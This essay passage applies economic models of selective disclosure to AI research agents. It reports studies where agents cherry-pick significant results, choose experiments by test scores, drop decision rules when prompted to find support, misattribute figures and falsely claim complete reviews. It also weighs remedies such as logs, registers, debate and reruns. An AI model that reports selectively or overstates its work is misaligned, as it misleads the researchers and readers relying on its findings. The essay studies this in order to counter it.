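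### Selection without a motive

Unlike the senders in the disclosure models, an AI agent may select evidence without aiming to persuade anyone. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that when an agent looks at the data, tries some alternatives and then revises its analysis, it has already let the results influence what it reports.

One test used survey data on immigration and support for welfare. Luna ran the same regression on six welfare questions and described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model." It then chose the question with the clearest estimate. When the researchers reran Luna on random subsets of the countries, it picked that analysis 16% of the time if the result was at least as significant as the original, and 6% of the time if it was less significant. The log may have accurately described what Luna was trying to do, but its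 choice still depended on the results.

Selection can also be built into the software around a model. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. Both generate many candidate experiments and use a scoring step, called a reward function, to decide which to develop or report. Researchers in this field normally set some data aside for testing and use it once, at the end, because choosing among methods by their test scores favors those that scored well by chance.

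Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
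|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. The reversal changed both systems' choices, and The AI Scientist v2 then picked the worst experiment about half the time. Nobody had asked either system to make its results look good. The experiment shows which candidates the systems prefer, but it doesn't measure how much that preference inflates the scores in their papers. Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date.

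The inflation depends on how much luck affects a score. If twenty equally good runs have scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average score 1.9 points above the true level. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a similar case from InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen. The agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Once Owen removed the selection that fell outside the rules, little of the claimed improvement was left.

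### Which way is the sender biased?

A used-car buyer can discount the seller's claims because he knows the seller wants him to think well of the car. Readers can discount an AI agent's report in the same way only if they know what the agent is selecting for. The obvious guess is that it selects the results its user wants to hear.

Older models did follow the user's lead when the prompt steered them strongly enough. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four models test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in 4,946 runs. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, some described it as plausible, and others told the agent to look for support. The strongest prompt explicitly encouraged the kind of search that produces false positives. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the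 strongest prompt than with the most skeptical one, depending on the dataset.

Describing the hypothesis as plausible had a much smaller effect. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, including 57% of those with the strongest prompt, but a gap remained among the runs it approved. So a user who asked for support could often get it from an analysis that passed review.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents political views instead, using the immigration data. Agents with anti-immigration views tended to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, and those with pro-immigration views the opposite. Gunsilius and colleagues got nearly the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant effects that matched their views. None of the agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5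 or GPT-6-Luna reported such effects.

Luna still reported selectively, however. The request that led to its "breadth check" was written as if from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the most compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna reported that a larger immigrant population was associated with lower support for government help for the unemployed, a finding such a client would hardly want. In 20 repeats on the full data, it led with the same analysis 13 times. With a matching anti-immigration request, it did so 11 times out of 20.

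In this test, Luna favored clear results over welcome ones. It behaved more like the investor in Gao and Lu's model than like the car seller. The investor profits from a price move in either direction and so publishes extreme evidence of both kinds. Readers of a report from such an agent have more reason to doubt the strength of an effect than its direction.

A direct instruction can change an AI system's conclusion with little change in the estimates behind it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the same immigration question. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 10% of its runs that the hypothesis was supported. When told to select results that supported the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 90% of its runs, although the distribution of its estimates hardly changed.

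An analyst normally needs a rule for turning many estimates into one conclusion, such as requiring four out of six to be negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that under the new prompt, Claude Code omitted its rule rather than relaxing it. A reader could have noticed the problem by looking at all the estimates, but not by reading the conclusion alone.

### Agents that hold back

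Some agents do not report selectively even when they could. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, then read the agents' code and raw model calls. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Of the 11 people asked for predictions, 7 had expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or keep searching until something was significant. Two papers are a small sample, but the check was unusually thorough.

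Luo and colleagues also gave each system two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one looked much better than the other. Neither system consistently reported the better-looking one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first. Neither system used test data for training. The AI Scientist v2 did prefer easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the best published scores and 18% when it couldn't.

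In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of a minimum-wage rise in New Jersey and asked for the most statistically compelling finding they could justify. Luna and two stronger OpenAI models were more likely to choose their original analysis when it gave a favorable result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was not, and it refused to lead with its most significant result, saying that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence."

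Sonnet often recognized the study, which might have explained its restraint, but it behaved much the same after the researchers disguised the data. Yet the same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the trials in which nothing worked.

Agents that refrain from selective reporting could make a significant result more informative, as deception-averse students made an A more informative in the urn experiment. If half of all agents run one planned analysis and the other half pick a result from twenty, a reader who can't tell them apart is back at a probability of 0.72.

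But to use that figure, the reader has to know the proportions, as a receiver in equilibrium does. These are hard to know for AI agents because behavior differs between models and, for Sonnet, between two fairly similar requests. Behavior also changes quickly, as it did when the effect of political views disappeared. A reader who relies on how agents behaved last year could correct for a bias that has disappeared and miss another that remains. This seems a more serious gap between the disclosure models and AI senders than the absence of a motive.

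### Reports that are wrong rather than selective

AI agents can mislead readers by reporting only some of their results, even when everything they report is true. Agents also make false statements, and a reader can't correct for these by guessing how many analyses the agents ran.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark in which nine agents wrote 135 papers on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of them on integrity. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. Among the numbers that lacked proper support, about four in five were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper said. Choosing the best run and describing it correctly would be selection, but attaching its score to another experiment, even by accident, violates the assumption that a sender can't alter her evidence.

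Other reports exaggerate how much work the agent did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention that it wasn't.

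This kind of overstatement also matters for selective reporting, because unraveling works only if a sender who shows everything can prove that it has. An agent can write that it has reported every analysis, but that statement alone doesn't prove it.

### Counting the analyses

An AI agent usually leaves a better record than the car seller does. Its log lists the commands it ran and their output, so someone with the log could often find out how many analyses it tried. But readers of the finished paper rarely have the log. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor only the papers, half of which came from projects that had selected results by test score. The auditor classified the papers correctly 53.5% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

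Without the log, even a reader who knows which agent wrote the report can only roughly guess how many analyses it ran. In the 20 runs by Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex fitted between 2 and 58 models per run for the same task, with an average of 18. Claude Code fitted between 14 and 107, with an average of 53. Human teams working on the question averaged 16, so agents don't always search more than people do. If the analyses were independent and had the error rates used above, a single supporting result would justify a belief of 0.91 if it came from Codex's 2-model run and 0.51 if it came from its 58-model run.

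Some agents disclose how many tests they ran. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus nearly always adjusted their significant results for the number of tests, which by their own count was typically more than 300. Luna did so 58% of the time. But the agents never returned the adjusted p-value as the headline finding, and the opening of the written report gave it for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent. A careful reader could find the adjusted figure further down and discount the finding accordingly. Many of Enke's subjects, however, ignored missing numbers that they could have counted, which suggests that many readers wouldn't make this correction.

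The agent's own count of its analyses may also be the wrong number to correct for. In the minimum-wage test, Sol counted 26 analyses and adjusted its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and between a quarter and a third of the time it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. The analyses it would have tried on different data also gave it chances to find a significant result, so counting only the ones it ran can understate how much it searched. But the count can overstate this if the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the others showed. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate that a correction based on how much Sol's choice depended on the results would raise its p-value only to 0.053.

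The models assume that the sender has a definite pool of N items. For an agent that decides what to try next after seeing each result, N depends partly on what it would have done after different results. Listing the possibilities in advance doesn't solve this, because agents make choices that nobody thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from the runs of Bertran and colleagues fell outside the categories prepared in advance. Fa and Culjak (2026) point out in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that evidence against a claim may be missing because nobody ran the experiments that would have refuted it. An agent that stops at its first success may never run those experiments, and so has no refuting results to disclose.

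Users can also choose which of an AI system's runs to report. Each of the runs by Alizadeh and colleagues started with no memory of the others. Someone could start twenty such sessions, keep the one with the best result and publish its complete log, which would accurately record a single modest analysis but not include the other nineteen. The results could vary widely. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about financial markets on one dataset and disagreed about as much as human research teams do. Bertran and colleagues conclude that the main danger of automated analyses is that there are so many of them, which makes it easy to pick a favorable run.

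An honest user can also mislead people. If she asks an AI agent for a finding and passes it on without reading the log, she has shown everything she has, but the agent has already selected what she received. This differs from the models, in which the sender knows what is in her pool. The user will probably also believe the result too strongly herself.

A developer could reveal the size of the pool. Suppose a company publishes its model's solutions to 400 mathematical problems and discloses that it gave the model 4,000. Readers can then work out that the model solved 10% of them. From the 400 solutions alone, they couldn't tell whether the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

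The pool of attempted problems matters here only for judging the model. A correct proof is still correct when the same system has failed on thousands of other problems, so a reader who can check it doesn't need to know how many attempts there were. By contrast, the value of a significant p-value as evidence depends on analyses the reader can't see.

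## What can a receiver do about withheld evidence?

When each seller has either one report or three and shows only the passing ones, the used-car buyer decides correctly in 70 of 108 cases. He would decide correctly in 76 if he saw every report. Several remedies could close some or all of this six-case gap, but they differ in what the buyer must be able to observe.

| Arrangement | What the buyer must be able to observe | Right decisions out of 108 |
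|---|---|---|
| The seller shows what she likes | Only what she shows | 70 |
| He draws one report at random and sees nothing else | Every report in the drawer | 72 |
| She shows what she likes, then he draws one at random | Every report in the drawer | 74 |
| She must show her oldest report and may add others | Which report is the oldest | 74 |
| A public register lists every inspection | How many reports exist | 76 |
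| A rival who has the same reports wants him to refuse | Only what the two of them show | 76 |
| She shows what she likes, and he hires his own mechanic | The car | 76 |

### Making the number of results public

A register of inspections helps the buyer even if it leaves out the results. If he knows that a car has had three inspections, a seller who shows one pass can't pretend that it was the only one. The seller would show any other passes, so the buyer can infer by the unraveling argument that the two withheld reports are failures.

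Medicine has the best-known registers. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting clinical trials, a committee of medical journal editors announced in 2004 that it would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant. The timing matters because a company that could register its trials afterward would register only the successful ones.

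A trial register can help a doctor infer what unpublished antidepressant trials found. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. A doctor who reads only the journals can't tell which trials are missing. But if a register lists a trial and no paper ever appears, the doctor can guess that the result was negative. At these publication rates, if half of all trials are positive, 96% of the unpublished ones are negative.

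Some journals offer registered reports, which *Practical routes to preregistration* describes. The journal reviews a study plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. *Registered reports* (2019) found a similar gap in research on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis, with 28.4% of tests significant in ordinary papers and 8.4% in registered reports. If neither phenomenon exists, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, so the registered reports look much like an unselected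 record.

These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of the format, because researchers choose it and may prefer it for hypotheses they already doubt. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers file a plan but no journal promises to publish the results, has a less consistent record. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of those published before 2000, 57% found a significant benefit, and null results became more common afterward. This change is hard to interpret, because registration spread during the later period but other research practices changed too.

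Registers are also incomplete. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (2025) found that 7.8% of company trials and a quarter of trials without industry sponsors were not properly registered. At California universities, researchers registered 64% of trials in advance and posted results on the register within five years for 44%, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025).

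An incomplete register is still useful. Suppose a quarter of the car sellers with three reports can keep their fails off the register. The buyer is then right in 74.5 cases on average, so he gets three-quarters of the benefit of a complete register. The omissions also hurt sellers whose only report is a pass, because the buyer's belief in their cars is 0.62 instead of 0.67. Without a register it would be 0.53.

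A register can also give senders less reason to collect evidence, as in Henry's model of costly research. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) finds that giving senders more freedom to hide results can lead them to reveal more. The weaker incentive to collect evidence is less of a worry when the receiver won't act without evidence, as when a regulator won't approve a drug without trials.

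For an AI agent, the closest thing to a register is a complete log of its work. Luo and colleagues tested how well an AI auditor could detect four kinds of bad practice in automated research, including selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that journals require the logs and code. Logs can also reveal choices unrelated to picking results. Both systems they studied sometimes created their own datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper.

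But a user can still run many sessions and submit only the log of the best one, like a company that registers a trial after it succeeds. To prevent this, either the count must come from someone who can see every session, such as the company that hosts the model, or the user must register each session before starting it.

### Letting the receiver choose what to check

If the buyer draws one report at random from the drawer, he is right in 72 cases, two more than when the seller chooses what to show. He often sees fewer reports this way, but he doesn't have to correct for the seller's selection or know how many reports she has.

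The receiver does better still if the sender shows the reports she likes and he then draws one at random from all she has. The draw matters when she has shown a single pass. If that is her only report, he draws it again, but if she is also hiding two fails, he draws one of them two-thirds of the time.

Random checks aren't always best, however. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one fact before deciding whether to grant a speaker's request. In one version, an employer wants to hire a worker whose ratings in two previous jobs average at least 1/2, but has time to call only one former employer. Each rating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

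| The employer's rule | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| Always call about the same job, and hire if the rating is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ask for both ratings, call about one at random, and hire if the worker told the truth about it | 1/4 |
| Let the worker choose the job, and hire if the rating is at least 2/3 | 1/6 |

The random check does poorly because an unqualified worker can tell the truth about one job and lie about the other, and the lie goes undetected half the time. Letting the worker choose which job is checked is better because the employer can set a higher standard to allow for that choice. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule has a probability of error below 1/6 here.

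They prove this by comparing workers in groups of three. Suppose instead that each rating is either good or bad, and the employer wants a worker with two good ones. If he can check only one rating, he can't always tell that worker from two others who have one good rating each, because each of them can make the same claim and pass one of the two possible checks. Whatever rule he uses, his chances of a mistake with these three workers add up to at least 1.

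Random checks can work better than a fixed rule when a claim rests on more facts. Another of their examples applies to an AI agent that claims its finding held up in at least two of three robustness checks. Each check was equally likely to succeed or fail, and the reader has time to rerun only one. If he uses a fixed rule, such as accepting the finding if the agent can show a success in either of the first two checks, he is wrong at least a quarter of the time. If he asks the agent to name two successes and reruns one of them at random, he is wrong only 3/16 of the time. An agent with no successes always fails this test, and an agent with exactly one passes half the time.

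The listener doesn't have to commit to the best rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the speaker has an optimal strategy that makes the listener want to follow the rule anyway.

In all these examples, the listener knows what there is to check. The employer, for instance, knows that the worker has had two jobs. If the worker might have had a third and left it out, calling one of the two employers he mentioned wouldn't reveal the third job.

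### Bringing in an opponent

Courts hear both sides partly because each has a reason to produce what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision maker may not need this competition if he is sophisticated and knows enough about the facts and the parties' interests. If he lacks either the sophistication or the knowledge, competition is not generally enough to bring everything out. But he needs less of both if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition for full revelation is that every state has some sender who wants it known.

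Suppose a rival dealer has copies of all the car seller's reports and wants the buyer to refuse the car. The seller shows every pass and the rival shows every fail, so the buyer sees every report without needing to know how many there are. Even a buyer who takes everything at face value gets the right answer.

This depends on the rival having the evidence. If he has copies only half the time, the buyer is right in 73 cases, halfway between 70 and 76.

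Uncertainty about who has the evidence can also make each side reveal less. Dye's manager runs a firm worth anything from 0 to 100 and knows its value half the time. On her own, she reveals any value above about 41. If an investor who wants a low price independently has the same chance of knowing the value, the manager reveals only values above 50, and the investor only those below 50. Silence looks less bad for the firm because the investor might be hiding good news, so the manager has less reason to speak.

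*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* proves that opposed senders always disclose less in this situation than they would alone, and concludes that some receivers would therefore prefer to hear from either sender alone. That conclusion can't be right when the two senders are equally likely to be informed, as they are here. The investor reveals values between 41 and 50 as often as the manager would have, and he also reveals values below 41, which she would have hidden. The market could lose from hearing both only if the sender it would otherwise hear from were more likely to be informed than the other.

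If the senders have independent evidence and can disclose it for free, each behaves as it would alone, and the receiver benefits from both reports. But when disclosure is costly, adding a sender can hurt the receiver. In an example from the same paper, a state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sender who wants the receiver to believe it is 1 has evidence that puts the probability of that at 0.7. Disclosing the evidence costs the sender as much as a drop of 0.36 in the probability the receiver assigns to 1.

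If the sender is alone, disclosure is worth 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, and silence would leave the receiver's belief at 0.31, so the sender discloses. Now suppose an opponent holds separate evidence. If the receiver still expected both sides to disclose evidence of this strength, silence would be worth about 0.38 to the sender. The sender thinks the state is probably 1, and so expects whatever the opponent discloses or withholds to move the receiver toward 1 on average. Both senders end up disclosing only conclusive evidence, and the receiver's average squared error rises from 0.186 to 0.190.

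The loss is small, but it occurs even though the receiver has gained a second source with the opposite bias. By contrast, when senders are penalized for hiding evidence, each discloses more when the others do, and an additional sender always helps. The paper gives the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims.

Senders may also collect less evidence when there are more of them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) find in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that each expert has less reason to acquire information when the others acquire more. A decision maker can therefore be better off consulting just one biased expert.

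AI researchers have proposed a similar arrangement called debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. If both models work from the same dataset, they can in principle find the same evidence, which is hard to arrange for people. But each model also needs enough room to show what the other left out.

In the earlier example, the reader's belief is 0.61 after an agent shows one supporting result picked from twenty independent analyses. If an opposing agent can reply with only one analysis that failed to support the claim, the reader's belief stays at 0.61, because twenty analyses will almost always include at least one failure even if the claim is true. If the opponent can show all the failures, the reader learns far more, because about four of the twenty should fail if the claim is true and about 19 if it is false.

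### Naming the required results in advance

A receiver can also limit selection by deciding which items the sender must show. Farina and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who asks every candidate about the same parts of their work experience. In the car example, if the buyer requires the oldest report and lets the seller add others, he makes 74 right decisions. This is as good as adding a random draw, and the buyer needs only a reliable date on each report, not access to the drawer.

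Farina and colleagues warn that removing all of the sender's choice can make a report less informative, as with the urns. Requiring more items, such as two letters of recommendation instead of one, is safer.

But receivers have limited attention. Regulators sometimes respond by requiring a summary, such as the nutrition label on packaged food. Farina and colleagues note that summaries lose information and that someone has to verify them. The gains may also be small when receivers make mistakes, as in the simulated disclosure mandate.

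Naming results in advance does little if nobody compares the final report with the plan. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (2017) cites a study in which only 13% of clinical trials reported outcomes that fully matched the registered ones. It also cites a comparison of psychology papers with their original plans, in which about 40% left out at least one experimental condition and about 70% left out at least one outcome measure. The missing measures were more likely to have had negative results.

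More recent trials have the same problem. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) examined trials with patients recovering from knee replacements. Of the 13 that researchers had registered in advance, only four reported a single main outcome that matched the registered one.

A fixed plan could remove most of the false findings that AI agents produce by searching, like those in the simulated employment trials. But a plan can turn out to be a poor one. Someone who has committed to one regression may discover a problem with the data that calls for a different regression. Registered reports allow minor changes with the editor's approval, and authors can add exploratory analyses after carrying out the planned ones. Readers can then give the two kinds of result different weight.

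### Running the analysis again

A car buyer can hire his own mechanic instead of trying to find out what the seller is hiding. If the mechanic is as accurate as the others, the buyer is right in 76 cases. The new report matters most when the seller discloses a single pass, because it helps the buyer distinguish sellers who have no other reports from those hiding two fails.

AI makes it much easier for a reader to rerun a data analysis himself. He then knows how many times he has run it and can look at every result. He may need several runs, since their conclusions can differ.

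The check is much stronger when it uses new data. An agent that searches through one dataset may find a pattern that arose by chance, and anyone who repeats the calculation on the same data will find it too. The pattern usually disappears in new data, as most of GPT-6-Luna's false findings did.

A new analysis is also less useful if the second system shares the first one's errors. For example, two agents built on the same model might make the same mistake when cleaning the data. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.61 after seeing one result picked from twenty, and a second agent then runs one planned analysis. As before, a planned analysis supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time.

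| Second agent's result | Belief if the second agent is independent | Belief if it repeats the first agent's conclusion half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Doesn't support the claim | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the second agent might be repeating the first agent's conclusion, agreement is much less informative, but disagreement is just as informative as before. This is because the agents in this example can disagree only when the second has reached its own conclusion. A reader who can't tell how much two systems have in common should therefore give more weight to their disagreement than to their agreement.

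The prospect of an independent check can also change what the sender discloses. If hiding evidence is costly, the sender discloses more. But if disclosure is costly, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* shows that the sender may disclose less, just as it would when facing an opponent. A receiver whose own source provides only a little information can end up worse off and might do better to promise in advance not to use it.
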